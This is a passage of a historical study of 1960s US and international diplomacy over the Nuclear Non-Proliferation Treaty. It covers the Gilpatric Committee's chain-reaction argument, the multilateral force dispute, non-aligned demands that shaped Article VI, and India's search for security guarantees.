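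Rusk suspected that the Soviet complaint about proliferation was a pretext. He told the West German ambassador in July 1965 that Gromyko had finally admitted to objecting to NATO and anything that strengthened it, according to the National Security Archive's *Non-proliferation* (1965). Rusk may have been right about the motive, but the Soviet Union would not sign a treaty that allowed the fleet, so the United States could not have both the fleet and the treaty.

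### Working on one capital at a time

Walt Rostow, McGhee's successor in policy planning, wanted to start from the arguments inside each government. Rostow (1964), in *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation*, listed six reasons for building a bomb:

- national pride
- a seat at the top table of East–West diplomacy
- influence over one's own superpower
- a deterrent in case allies failed to help
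- more weight in other disputes
- access to advanced technology

A government had to weigh the arguments for acquiring nuclear weapons against the greater risk of nuclear war, trouble with neighbours, the danger of becoming a target, the possible loss of a superpower's protection, and the cost. Washington had to weaken the arguments for acquiring them and strengthen the arguments against, using means that would differ from country to country.

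Rostow suggested giving India other outlets for national pride, such as scientific projects or a seat on the UN Security Council, and reminding it how Pakistan might react. American officials could tactfully explain to Japan that a small nuclear force would make it more vulnerable and dilute American protection. Israel feared that Western help would come too late in a fast Arab attack, and would need some mixture of pressure and reassurance. Sweden's decision would probably depend on whether all the other efforts succeeded. Rostow left out West Germany, which he called a "peculiarly complex case".

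He did not expect much from general arms control measures, because moral objections to the bomb were real but not decisive for any government. Governments would probably accept such measures only after Washington had dealt with their other concerns. He hoped instead that Britain would join the MLF and tell the Indians and Japanese that it regretted building its own bomb.

Pressure on individual states had limits. In a June 1966 memorandum, now hosted by George Washington University, the State Department considered threatening to end economic aid to India and withdraw all assurances of political and military help if it built a bomb. Officials noted that carrying out the threat would probably drive the Indians to rely on their own means at once.

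Rostow's remark about Sweden also pointed to a difficulty with his method, since a country that watched all the others could not be treated as a separate case. In a position paper of August 1964, which appears in the State Department's *Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, the arms control agency therefore proposed to work on individual governments while negotiating a general agreement. The partial test ban had shown, it argued, that regional rivals might accept limits in a worldwide agreement that they would not accept in a deal with each other. The agency also thought that these two efforts and the MLF's supporters depended equally on each other. If India, Israel, Japan or Sweden built a bomb, it reasoned, the Germans would come to feel that settling for a share in the MLF fleet had given them second-class status.

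### The Gilpatric Committee

After the Chinese test, Johnson asked for a higher-level look at the problem, and in November 1964 he appointed the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation. It is usually called the Gilpatric Committee after its chairman, Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense. Its ten members included McCloy, former CIA director Allen Dulles, and the scientists George Kistiakowsky and Herbert York.

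The committee began with four possible policies. The first was to tolerate or even assist some new nuclear powers, and the second was to keep the existing policy of opposing them where that required little sacrifice. The third was to accept substantial sacrifices and risks to stop the spread, and the fourth was to put non-proliferation above every other aim and try to reduce the existing arsenals too. The committee chose the third. The historian Hal Brands, whom Miller cites, thinks that a briefing by McNamara on 7 January 1965 settled the matter. McNamara had liked the idea of an Asian nuclear force a few weeks earlier, but now told the members that nobody could control selective proliferation once it began.

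In their report to Johnson on 21 January, the members wrote that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return". Nuclear power programmes were giving many countries the knowledge and materials for a bomb, and China had shown that even a country with modest industry could make one. Without energetic action, an accelerating spread might begin "within a matter of months".

The committee's first priority was a treaty open to as many countries as possible, and it wanted strong pressure on West Germany, France, India, Japan, Israel, Egypt and Sweden to join. It also adopted much of Rostow's approach. India, for instance, might receive an assurance of American action against a nuclear attack, scientific help and support for a larger role at the UN. It would risk losing aid if it built a bomb. But the members thought such measures would probably fail without a broad international prohibition.

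They asked a good deal of the United States as well:

- a comprehensive test ban, even if France and China stayed out, with the fewest inspections on Soviet soil that would still make it workable
- a verified cut-off in the production of fissile material for weapons
- a verified freeze on strategic missiles and bombers, with agreed reductions in strategic forces of perhaps 30 per cent
- a halt of 18 to 24 months in building new launchers for intercontinental missiles and missile defences
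- a NATO strategy that relied less on tactical nuclear weapons

The committee did not make the treaty conditional on any of this. It reasoned that other countries were unlikely to give up the bomb indefinitely while the two superpowers continued their arms race. Non-aligned diplomats made the same kind of prediction about what other countries would accept, but this one came from a panel of American bankers, generals, lawyers and scientists who had no interest in embarrassing Washington.

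The committee's members agreed on the aim but not on how to handle West Germany. Several thought that the MLF or something like it might be essential. Others preferred to offer the Germans more consultation and to warn them that American troops would leave if they built a bomb. A third group wanted to stress reunification, which a German bomb would put out of reach. The committee therefore told the government to keep looking for alternatives to the MLF and not to delay treaty talks for it in the meantime.

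Johnson kept the report secret. In a memorandum quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told him that Rusk had "real doubts" about the recommendations and that he would probably want to reserve his own position. The White House never issued the committee's draft directive. But in June 1965 Johnson ordered the arms control agency to prepare a programme against the further spread of nuclear weapons, which Miller takes as a sign that he accepted the committee's conclusions in practice.

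### The chain reaction, link by link

The committee's case against selective proliferation rested on an argument about chain reactions. Some people were tempted to accept an Indian or Japanese bomb as a counterweight to China's, its members wrote, but they did not believe that the spread "would or could be stopped there". Their argument had four premises:

1. China's bomb was pushing India and Japan towards decisions to build their own.
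2. If either did so, countries such as Pakistan, Israel and Egypt would probably follow.
3. It was then unrealistic to expect West Germany and other European countries to hold back.
4. Once the first of these countries had started, nobody could stop the rest.

An outcome that depends on several steps can be unlikely even when each step is likely. If, with invented figures, the first step had a 60 per cent chance, and each of the next two had a 70 per cent chance once the step before had happened, the chance of a German bomb by this route would be about 29 per cent. That is still plenty of reason to act, but it is lower than the committee's wording implied.

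Officials also disagreed about the order in which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, though they seem to have been more certain that one country's bomb would lead to others. In December 1964 Gilpatric expected an Indian bomb to lead to a Pakistani one, then an Egyptian one and then an Israeli one, while a Japanese bomb would affect Germany and Italy. A State Department paper of the same week projected that Indonesia and Australia would follow India and Japan.

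| Link | What happened |
|---|---|
| China to India | India tested a device in 1974, nearly ten years after China |
| China to Japan | Japan built no bomb and ratified the NPT in 1976 |
| India to Pakistan | Pakistan began a weapons programme in 1972 and tested in 1998 |
| India to Israel | Israel had a bomb by about 1967, before India tested |
| India or Israel to Egypt | Egypt built no bomb and ratified the NPT in 1981 |
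| On to West Germany | West Germany built no bomb and ratified the NPT in 1975 |

The predicted link from India to Pakistan proved the most accurate. But Pakistan's leaders launched their programme after losing a war to India in 1971, more than two years before the Indian test, so they were reacting to India's army as well as its nuclear potential. Israel got the bomb too, but it had begun work before China's test and needed no Indian example. West Germany and Japan both ratified the NPT after India's test, when the committee would have expected them to be moving towards nuclear weapons.

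This was an imperfect test of the argument. The committee was describing what would happen if Washington did too little, but by 1974 the NPT was in force and the United States had strengthened its assurances to Japan. India also called its explosion peaceful and did not test again until 1998, which gave other governments less to react to. A believer in the chain can say that the treaty broke it. The fourth premise is harder to defend, because the committee claimed that nobody could stop the spread after an Indian bomb, yet the spread along the committee's route ended with Pakistan.

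The committee had also been thinking mainly of fear, prestige and the discovery that a poor country could build a bomb. Miller adds that one country's bomb can lead to another's by strengthening the bomb's supporters in a second country, showing that the political penalties are bearable, or creating a new supplier. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan later became such a supplier, selling enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The chain continued in that sense, but towards countries the committee had not named.

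### From the fleet to Articles I and II

In December 1964 Johnson told American officials not to press the allies for a binding agreement on the MLF. He did not cancel the proposal, and it continued to block the treaty even though nobody was building the fleet. In April 1965 William Foster, the head of the arms control agency, warned that the government might end up without the MLF and also miss its chance for a treaty while defending it.

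Foster proposed a text that would neither forbid nor permit the transfer of weapons to groups of states. Under his plan, Washington would tell Moscow privately that it was not pressing its allies to create the fleet, and let the Soviets draw their own conclusions. His colleagues approved the neutral wording that month. But the draft the United States submitted in August still protected the European option, because the State Department did not want a quarrel with Bonn.

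In March 1966 the Americans tried to meet the Soviet objection by defining "control" of nuclear weapons as the ability to fire them without a concurrent decision by an existing nuclear power. Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet delegate, had already told them that this would allow everything except the last stage of proliferation, since a non-nuclear ally could still own the weapons and have them at its disposal.

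A smaller exchange that month was more promising. Oleg Grinevsky, a member of the Soviet delegation, told the Americans that Moscow would make speeches against NATO's existing nuclear arrangements but would not insist that the treaty prohibit them. Moscow wanted to stop joint possession, use and control. If he was right, the United States could keep its own weapons in West Germany and consult the Germans about them, provided it gave up joint ownership.

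NATO then did this by giving its non-nuclear members a part in planning for the use of the weapons instead of a share in them, through a Nuclear Planning Group that began work formally in 1967. McNamara said in December 1966 that the group would end talk of the MLF. By then the negotiators had tentative wording for Articles I and II that protected what each side cared about most. The ban on transfers in Article I covers "any recipient whatsoever", which includes a group of allies. Neither article mentions consultation, or American weapons that stay under American control on an ally's soil.

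### Why Washington chose a treaty

Miller argues that fear of a chain reaction of proliferation, which he calls "nuclear dominoes", moved American policy from selective opposition to a general ban. In his account, a friendly country's bomb may make that ally harder to control or draw the United States into a war. But it also helps to deter a shared enemy, and accepting it lets Washington avoid a quarrel over trying to prevent it. If each case stood alone, a government could choose which bombs to oppose.

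Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an Indian bomb by itself would bring the United States 2 points of benefit, and that the bombs it might provoke elsewhere would together do 8 points of harm. If the chance of provoking them is 10 per cent, the Indian bomb still brings a net benefit of 1.2 points. At 50 per cent, it does a net harm of 2 points. Two officials who agreed on the value of every bomb could therefore still disagree about India if one put the chance of a chain reaction below 25 per cent and the other put it above.

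Miller's evidence comes from before and after the Chinese test. Between 1961 and 1963 Soviet diplomats repeatedly told the Americans that the MLF stood in the way of a treaty, but the Americans would not give it up. After the test, the strongest advocates of a general ban (Gilpatric, McNamara and the arms control agency) all argued that one new nuclear power would lead to others. In June 1966 McNamara urged Rusk to reconsider the American position because pressure for a bomb was growing in India. Two days later Johnson told the National Security Council that others would undoubtedly follow if India went nuclear. Even Ball, who had defended the MLF, warned Johnson that month of a chain reaction.

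Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman give the superpowers a narrower motive in "Superpower Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty" (2013). They argue that Washington and Moscow wanted to keep control of their allies after France and China had shown how independent an ally with a bomb could become. The Gilpatric Committee did warn that American influence would wane as more countries armed. Miller replies that many officials remained open to sharing weapons with allies well into the 1960s, and that some of them thought a refusal would make West Germany more independent. An official who wanted to control allies could therefore favour the shared fleet as easily as the treaty.

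Dane Swango's 2009 doctoral thesis presents the treaty as a means of stopping India and West Germany from getting nuclear weapons while appearing to treat all countries equally. Johnson was certainly thinking about India in June 1966, but Miller points out that he feared an Indian bomb largely because of what other countries would do next, and that his government was also pressing Israel and reassuring Japan.

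Miller explains well why Washington wanted a ban that covered its friends, but he has more trouble explaining the timing. Ten months after the Chinese test, the United States was still protecting the European option in its draft treaty, and it did not give way until the autumn of 1966. Over the same period, the fleet was losing support for reasons unconnected with India. Bonn had asked Washington to postpone it until after the German elections of September 1965, and by that November the German leaders sensed that the plan was making no progress. Washington therefore had less to give up for a treaty as it grew more afraid that one new nuclear state would lead to others. We cannot tell from the documents Miller quotes how far the Americans would have gone if the fleet had still been popular.

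The intelligence agencies did not share the committee's alarm, although their January 1966 estimate allowed for a snowball effect. Policymakers acted on a danger that their own analysts thought less likely. This fits Miller's emphasis on fear, but it also makes that fear poor evidence of what would have happened without a treaty. Miller leaves Soviet motives for later research. The Soviet Union had to agree to any treaty, and its diplomats talked mostly about West Germany, so Swango's explanation may fit Moscow better than it fits Washington.

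## The non-aligned demand for disarmament instead

The superpowers' wording of Articles I and II barred the nuclear powers from handing weapons to others and everyone else from acquiring them, but it left the nuclear powers free to build as many more as they liked. The eight non-aligned members of the Geneva committee wanted a treaty that restrained this build-up too.

The non-aligned states' demand for disarmament was older than the negotiations. Betre and Mian, in *The Strength of Our Weakness* (2025), trace it to the Bandung Conference in Indonesia in April 1955, where 29 Asian and African governments called for a ban on making, testing and using nuclear weapons. Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia and India were among them, and ten years later in Geneva the same governments were asking for much less.

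### The memorandum of September 1965

On 15 September 1965, four weeks after the United States submitted its draft treaty, the eight replied with a joint memorandum, ENDC/158, which the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament (1965) attached to its report to the General Assembly. The eight called a non-proliferation treaty "only a means to an end". The end was general and complete disarmament, and nuclear disarmament in particular. They therefore wanted the treaty "coupled with or followed by tangible steps" to halt the arms race and to limit, reduce and eliminate existing weapons and their means of delivery.

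The memorandum was less than a page long and named no particular step. The word "or" let a government that wanted disarmament at once sign the same sentence as one prepared to wait. The eight called for a comprehensive test ban in a second memorandum submitted the same day.

### Resolution 2028 and the "acceptable balance"

The eight then took their case to New York. On 19 November 1965 the General Assembly adopted their draft as resolution 2028 (XX), by an overwhelming majority. It asked the Geneva committee to negotiate a treaty based on five principles:

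- **(a)** no loopholes that might let nuclear or non-nuclear powers proliferate nuclear weapons, directly or indirectly, in any form
- **(b)** "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between the nuclear and non-nuclear powers
- **(c)** a step towards general and complete disarmament and, more particularly, nuclear disarmament
- **(d)** acceptable and workable provisions to make the treaty effective
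- **(e)** nothing to prevent groups of states from keeping their own regions free of nuclear weapons

The debate two weeks earlier in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1372nd Meeting* (1965) suggests why so many governments could vote for this. The delegate of Cyprus praised the draft for borrowing from American, Soviet and non-aligned sources, and Peru's delegate called it a compromise. Pakistan's delegate asked whether the principles were a moral exhortation or conditions that a treaty had to meet, but the meeting adjourned before anyone answered.

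Governments could read principle (b) in at least two ways. India took "balance" to mean that nuclear and non-nuclear countries should accept the same duty to stop making nuclear weapons. Mexico took it to mean a fair exchange of different duties, in which countries that gave up nuclear weapons would receive nuclear technology and a commitment to negotiate on disarmament. Both could cite the resolution, and so could the superpowers, who only had to argue that their own draft was balanced enough.

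### The memorandum of August 1966

The eight were more specific in their next joint memorandum on the treaty, ENDC/178, dated 19 August 1966, which the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament (1966) also sent on to the General Assembly. They regretted that there was still no agreement on a treaty. They recognised that both superpowers' drafts were older than the resolution and so could not have paid full attention to the five principles, and they listed the steps that individual members had suggested:

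- a comprehensive test ban
- a complete halt to the production of fissile material for weapons
- a freeze on nuclear weapons and their means of delivery, followed by gradual reductions
- a ban on the use of nuclear weapons
- assurances of security for states without them

They regarded the test ban and the cut-off as effective non-proliferation measures in themselves. In a memorandum two days earlier, they had argued that a ban on underground tests would make it practically impossible for non-nuclear countries to develop nuclear weapons for a very long time, and would hinder the nuclear powers in refining theirs.

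But the eight did not say which of the five steps a treaty had to contain. They wrote that the steps could appear in it "as part of its provisions or as declaration of intention", so either a binding halt to production or a declaration of intent would have met their terms. They did call periodic reviews essential, partly so that members could check whether the promised disarmament had happened.

### Inside the treaty, alongside it or afterwards

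These joint texts covered three different demands, which became easier to tell apart once the superpowers had produced a common draft in August 1967.

| Demand | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Binding limits inside the treaty | India, for a halt to weapons production; Romania, for legal duties to adopt measures towards eliminating nuclear weapons |
| Other measures negotiated at the same time | Sweden, in its public proposals of 1967 |
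| A promise of later negotiations | Mexico; Sweden by early 1968; India, for cuts in existing stocks |

Romania was a Warsaw Pact member, not one of the eight, and its delegate, Nicolae Ecobesco, was criticising a draft that the Soviet Union had co-written. India appears twice because it wanted the nuclear powers to stop production at once, but would accept a promise about the weapons they already had.

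Italy, a NATO member, had suggested another way to put pressure on the nuclear powers. Under its draft declaration of September 1965, countries without nuclear weapons would renounce them for a fixed number of years, provided that enough others did the same. Before the period ended, they would consult about extending it and consider what progress had been made on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and reducing arsenals. This would have given the nuclear powers a deadline, which no version of the disarmament clause ever did. But a temporary promise would also have given each country less assurance about its neighbours than a permanent one.

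The eight had begun to disagree about tactics before the superpowers' common draft appeared. According to the *Note on Meeting of the Non-Aligned Group* (1967), their deputy delegates met privately on 10 March 1967 at Sweden's suggestion. Tello of Mexico wanted them to agree quickly on a minimum common position, because he thought nothing could be changed once the Americans and Soviets had a joint text. Osman of Egypt refused, saying that the group was neither a sub-committee nor a bloc and that Egypt wanted to stay free to state its views in the full committee. He would consider a joint paper only towards the end of the year.

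When the common draft arrived, India, Sweden, Mexico, Egypt and Brazil each proposed their own changes, so a superpower could reject one country's proposal without fearing that all eight non-aligned governments would refuse to sign.

### Trivedi's case for stopping everyone

V. C. Trivedi, India's delegate, objected to the common description of the non-aligned demand as a price for signing. IAI, an Italian institute of international affairs, used the word *contropartite*, meaning things given in return, and Lord Chalfont of Britain had also spoken of a price. "Nobody wants any compensation", Trivedi told the other delegates on 27 June 1967, according to the committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1967). India wanted a balanced treaty because it thought no other kind would stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

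He distinguished disarmament, which meant reducing arms, from what he called "non-armament", which meant not making more of them. A rule requiring every country to stop producing nuclear weapons would not reduce any stockpile, so he thought it belonged in a non-proliferation treaty under principle (b). Reductions came under principle (c) and could be handled separately.

Trivedi set out the full argument on 28 September, in the *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967). He said that further proliferation was only the consequence of past and present proliferation. Countries without nuclear weapons felt threatened by the arsenals of those that had them, so a treaty that let those arsenals grow would leave the cause of proliferation in place. He pointed out that British and French delegates had warned in the 1950s that more countries would build the bomb unless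 the existing nuclear powers stopped production. France and China had since built it.

This history supported his argument less than he suggested. The United States and the Soviet Union kept producing bombs and new nuclear powers appeared, but that does not show that a halt in production would have stopped new powers from appearing. France, one of the countries that gave the warning, had its own reasons for wanting a bomb.

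Another weakness of Trivedi's proposal was that, like the superpowers' text, it would not have stopped the growth of China's arsenal, the one India feared most. He wanted Article II to say that every party would stop making nuclear weapons, with inspectors at enrichment and plutonium separation plants in all countries. But he acknowledged that China was completely opposed to signing any such treaty.

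Trivedi weakened his case further by asking for the treaty to exempt nuclear explosives meant for peaceful purposes. E. L. M. Burns of Canada replied that such a device was no different from a weapon, as experts the committee consulted that spring had agreed. Trivedi would accept international regulation of peaceful explosions if it applied to everyone. Even so, his version of the treaty would have stopped the superpowers from adding to their arsenals while allowing India to develop the kind of device it exploded in 1974.

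Burns also disputed the meaning of "proliferation". In the *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Sixth Meeting* (1967), he traced the word back through earlier UN resolutions, which had asked the nuclear powers not to give up control of their weapons and other states not to make any. On that reading, it meant an increase in the number of nuclear powers, not in the size of their stocks.

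Burns was right about the early resolutions, but Trivedi had better support in the recent ones. Principle (a) referred to proliferation by nuclear powers, though this could mean giving weapons away. Trivedi also cited resolution 2153 A (XXI) of 1966, which by his account made preventing larger arsenals one of three aims of the treaty. Even Chalfont had used the phrase "vertical proliferation" for the growth of existing stocks. But this support could not oblige the superpowers to sign a treaty that followed the resolutions.

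### "No non-proliferation treaty"

American allies put the case against linking the treaty to disarmament most fully. Chalfont told the committee on 23 February 1967 that the nuclear powers could not agree on any measure of disarmament in the time left to conclude a treaty (*Final Verbatim Record of the Two Hundred and Eighty-Eighth Meeting*, 1967). He argued that signing the treaty would relax tensions and make further agreements easier. He also thought the treaty would not last unless such agreements followed within a reasonable period. He therefore considered it unnecessary, as well as imprudent, to insist on them first.

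Burns put it more bluntly that October. He said that making other countries' renunciation of nuclear weapons depend on a legal duty for the nuclear powers to disarm would ensure there was no treaty at all. He compared nuclear weapons to smallpox, arguing that if five people had caught it, nobody would insist on curing them before allowing quarantine or vaccination.

The comparison answers a demand to abolish existing arsenals first. It is a weaker answer to India's demand for a halt to production, because the five nuclear powers, the patients in the comparison, were deliberately adding to their arsenals and could have stopped. Trivedi had also answered the appeal to realism by saying that if it was unrealistic to expect the nuclear powers to accept limits, it was equally unrealistic to expect threatened countries to be enthusiastic about a treaty that limited only them.

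Mexico agreed with Burns about what was possible. On 19 September 1967, Jorge Castañeda said that requiring specific and immediate disarmament measures would amount to opposing the existence of a treaty (*Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting*, 1967). Trivedi himself conceded nine days later that the nuclear powers were not prepared to consider a disarmament programme in the text. He asked instead for a separate article, linked to the review conference, affirming their "solemn resolve" to take meaningful measures.

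### What Washington and Moscow might have accepted

The test ban looked like the most promising measure because both superpowers said they wanted one, but they disagreed about how to verify it. Seismometers could detect most underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. British scientists reported in 1965 that some events of magnitude 4.0 or more would remain unidentifiable from a distance. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, and the Soviet Union refused.

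The non-aligned delegations tried to narrow the gap over verification. In September 1965 Sweden proposed a "detection club" whose members would share seismic records. By then, good stations could detect an explosion of about one kiloton from as far as 10,000 kilometres away, but few countries could monitor the whole world from their own territory. Under another idea, "verification by challenge", a government accused of testing would have to reassure the other parties, perhaps by inviting inspectors. If its explanation did not satisfy them, they could leave the treaty. On 29 June 1967 Alva Myrdal, the head of the Swedish delegation, offered further technical suggestions for ending the deadlock, as her colleague Edelstam later reminded the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament.

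In the summer of 1965 the Soviet Union did accept one compromise, an Egyptian proposal to ban underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75 and suspend smaller ones until the powers had agreed on a complete ban. The United States repeated that it was ready for a comprehensive ban with adequate verification. The Egyptian plan did not meet that condition, because nobody could have been sure that the smaller tests had stopped.

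Verification was one obstacle, and the American Joint Chiefs' wish to keep testing was another. In 1974 the two superpowers signed a treaty that banned underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They could have set a much lower limit if detection had been their only concern. A low threshold may therefore have been technically possible in the 1960s, but it would have stopped tests that both governments wanted.

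On the cut-off, the United States was the one pressing for an agreement. On 10 August 1966 an American expert showed the Geneva delegations how inspectors could check that a closed plutonium reactor stayed closed. They would thread a metal tape containing a little cobalt through it. If anyone restarted the reactor, neutrons would turn some of the cobalt into a radioactive form that remained detectable for years. The tape also contained a randomly twisted tantalum wire, whose X-ray image would show whether anyone had swapped the tape. Four people could install the system in two days to a week.

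The method could not find a secret reactor, and it did nothing about enrichment plants. But it shows that Washington had worked out some of the practical details of a cut-off. The United States could also do without new production, because it already had a large stock of weapons material. For the Soviet Union, a cut-off would have meant admitting inspectors and freezing the American lead.

Limits on missiles were no closer. Castañeda presented Mexico's disarmament article, and Adrian Fisher of the United States spoke next and explained his government's decision to deploy a limited missile defence against China. McNamara had announced the decision the day before. Fisher argued that it made the committee's work more urgent.

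The superpowers were therefore very unlikely to accept a treaty with a test ban and a cut-off in 1967. In the invented example near the start, holding out for that treaty made sense only if the chance of success was above five-eighths, assuming that failure also meant losing the treaty on offer. Nothing in the two governments' behaviour suggested the chance was that high. A test ban alone was more likely than a cut-off, but it would have required Washington to overrule its military chiefs and one side to give way on inspection.

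Asking for a stronger promise in the disarmament article carried little risk, because the co-chairmen could reject the amendment without abandoning the treaty. The eight non-aligned governments never threatened together not to sign, so we do not know how much the co-chairmen would have conceded to such a threat.

### How Article VI took shape

The superpowers' draft of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. The preamble described ending the manufacture of nuclear weapons and eliminating stockpiles as part of a treaty on general and complete disarmament, so governments could postpone these steps until they had agreed to give up nearly all their other weapons too.

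Castañeda thought the nuclear powers could do better than this. He said they could not promise to conclude future disarmament agreements with one another, but they could promise to try. He proposed an article under which they would negotiate in good faith, and in which the individual measures no longer depended on general disarmament. He admitted that this would be "an imperfect obligation" because it carried no sanctions. Burns doubted that a duty to negotiate was any better than a declaration of intent, but said Canada would not object if the nuclear powers agreed.

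The co-chairmen put a weaker version of Castañeda's article into their revised draft of January 1968. The table compares the successive texts.

| Text | Who must negotiate | On what |
|---|---|---|
| August 1967 draft | nobody; preamble only | – |
| Mexico, September 1967 | each nuclear-weapon state, "with all speed and perseverance" | agreements on a test ban, an end to manufacture, the elimination of stockpiles and delivery systems, and general disarmament |
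| January 1968 draft | every party | measures to end the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, and a treaty on general disarmament |
| Final Article VI | every party | the same, with the arms race to end "at an early date" and the word "nuclear" before disarmament |

The January draft named no measures and no longer placed the duty on the nuclear powers in particular. Myrdal discussed these losses on 8 February 1968, in the *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Sixty-Third Meeting* (1968). She asked how non-nuclear countries could be expected to renounce the bomb for good while the nuclear powers were engaged in "an interminable nuclear escalation". Like Trivedi, she denied that she was asking for a quid pro quo.

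She nevertheless accepted most of the draft. She said that a duty to reach agreements was hardly feasible in law, and that a list of measures might do harm if a chance came up to agree on something else first. She asked for only two additions to the article, the phrase "at an early date" and the word "nuclear". She also wanted the preamble to recall the pledge in the 1963 test ban treaty to seek an end to all tests, and proposed that members be able to hold further review conferences every five years. The final treaty includes all four changes. It also includes a British amendment, which she supported, that lets the conferences review the aims in the preamble as well as the articles.

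Myrdal had less success with inspections. Sweden had wanted to forbid exports of uranium and other nuclear material to any country unless the material would be subject to inspection there. This would have kept imported material out of the nuclear powers' weapons programmes, achieving a small part of a cut-off. The final Article III requires inspection only of exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, and Myrdal called the omission a loophole. A Swedish uranium exporter could still insist on peaceful use, but the treaty did not require this.

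Betre and Mian, following Shaker, credit pressure from non-aligned countries with getting a disarmament obligation into the treaty. This is right if "non-aligned" means the eight-country group in Geneva. It is less accurate if the term means the Non-Aligned Movement, founded in 1961, because Mexico and Sweden, which supplied most of the wording, never belonged to it.

In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice read more into Article VI than Castañeda had claimed for it. The judges found an obligation to pursue nuclear disarmament negotiations in good faith and to "bring to a conclusion" those negotiations. The drafting history supports a narrower reading, since Castañeda had said that the nuclear powers could not promise to conclude agreements, and the co-chairmen had dropped even his phrase about negotiating to arrive at them. The Court's reading has some logic, because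 a government that negotiates for decades without meaning to finish is hardly acting in good faith. But when several governments must agree, it is hard to say which one is at fault if the talks fail.

### What became of the promise

Both sides in Geneva predicted that the treaty would depend on disarmament. Trivedi expected threatened countries to be unenthusiastic about one-sided limits, and Chalfont and Burns thought the treaty would not last if the arms race continued. The superpowers agreed on some limits to missiles and missile defences in 1972, but the world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s. The treaty still gained members throughout this period.

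Four of the eight non-aligned states in the negotiations (Ethiopia, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden) had joined the treaty by the time it took effect. Egypt followed in 1981, Burma in 1992 and Brazil in 1998, while India has never joined. Most of these governments evidently came to think the treaty worth having without the disarmament they had asked for.

The non-aligned states kept pressing for disarmament at the treaty's review conferences. In 1975 Mexico and others proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspend underground tests for ten years once the treaty had 100 members, but the three refused. The conferences of 1980 and 1990 ended without an agreed declaration, largely because there was still no comprehensive test ban. In 1995 the members adopted principles and objectives that, the Acronym Institute notes, placed nuclear disarmament after universal membership and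 non-proliferation. The document set 1996 as the target for a test ban and called for immediate talks on a cut-off in the production of fissile material for weapons.

Five years later, the members agreed on thirteen practical steps for carrying out Article VI, including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals. The initiative came mainly from the New Agenda Coalition, whose members included Brazil, Egypt, Mexico and Sweden, four of the eight non-aligned states that had made the same demand more than thirty years earlier. In 2017, many non-nuclear states adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons.

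Governments completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and several have not, including the United States, China and India. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India refused to sign because the text contained no timetable for nuclear disarmament, an objection Trivedi might also have made, and it tested weapons in 1998. Even so, most nuclear-armed states have refrained from test explosions since the late 1990s.

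The cut-off has made less progress as a treaty. At the 2000 review conference the American ambassador, Robert Grey, said that his government was "profoundly disappointed" that no negotiations were under way, in a statement published by the US government's International Information Programs (2000). By then the United States, Britain, France and Russia had all announced that they no longer made fissile material for weapons. Much of what the eight had asked for in 1966 had therefore happened without an agreement. Governments have still not concluded a treaty, and Pakistan has blocked the talks since 2009, arguing that a halt to production would leave India with the larger stock.

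## States that could keep the option to build a bomb

The non-aligned delegations compared the treaty with a stronger one. A state that could build a bomb also had to compare it with not signing, which would leave it free to build a bomb later, perhaps after its neighbours had given up that freedom. India, West Germany, Italy and Australia valued this freedom for different reasons. All four hesitated over whether to sign, and only India stayed out of the treaty.

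### The State Department's forecast of July 1965

Before there was a treaty to sign, the State Department tried to predict which countries would join one. On 15 July 1965 Thomas Hughes, the head of its intelligence bureau, sent Rusk a survey of a dozen governments. Hughes (1965), in *Attitudes of Selected Countries on Accession to a US-Soviet Co-sponsored Draft Agreement*, assumed that the superpowers had agreed on a text, which he thought unlikely at the time.

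| Country | Hughes's forecast | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| India | Would probably join if Pakistan did and both superpowers gave satisfactory guarantees; otherwise a good chance of refusal | Never joined |
| West Germany | Would fight the treaty behind the scenes, then sign once many others had | Signed 1969, ratified 1975 |
| Italy | Would support it | Signed 1969, ratified 1975 |
| Japan | Would join quickly | Signed 1970, ratified 1976 |
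| Sweden | Would stall, then probably sign | Signed 1968, ratified 1970 |
| Israel and Egypt | Good chance that both would join if each was certain of the other | Egypt signed 1968, ratified 1981; Israel never joined |

Hughes was mostly right about who would sign, but he expected less trouble from Italy and Japan than they gave. He left out Australia, although McNamara had put it on his list of eight two years earlier. He also said that asking India to sign might start a domestic debate that ended in a decision to build the bomb.

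### India and a guarantee against China

India's neighbour China had nuclear weapons and was not going to sign the treaty. In public Trivedi argued that all countries should stop producing nuclear weapons, but in 1967 Indian diplomats were also seeking a promise of help against China. That February the Soviet government gave them a draft declaration that a nuclear attack on a non-nuclear state would require action by the UN Security Council, and above all by its nuclear-armed permanent members. L. K. Jha, the prime minister's secretary, took this draft, a longer Soviet one and some Indian alternatives to Washington in April.

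According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Rusk told Gromyko in June that such a promise might bring the United States into conflict with the Soviet Union, for example if Moscow backed China in a war with India. He did not want a nuclear war with the Soviet Union just to get India's signature. Gromyko replied that the draft did not go beyond what the UN Charter already required, in which case it would have given India nothing new.

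The Americans drafted their own version that October as a Security Council resolution. According to the agency's history (U.S. Department of State, 2018), Washington told its delegation that the text would create "no new security commitments for nuclear-weapon states". The British diplomat Sir Harold Beeley asked whether the Americans meant to suggest that military help was possible without committing themselves to it, and Foster said that was correct.

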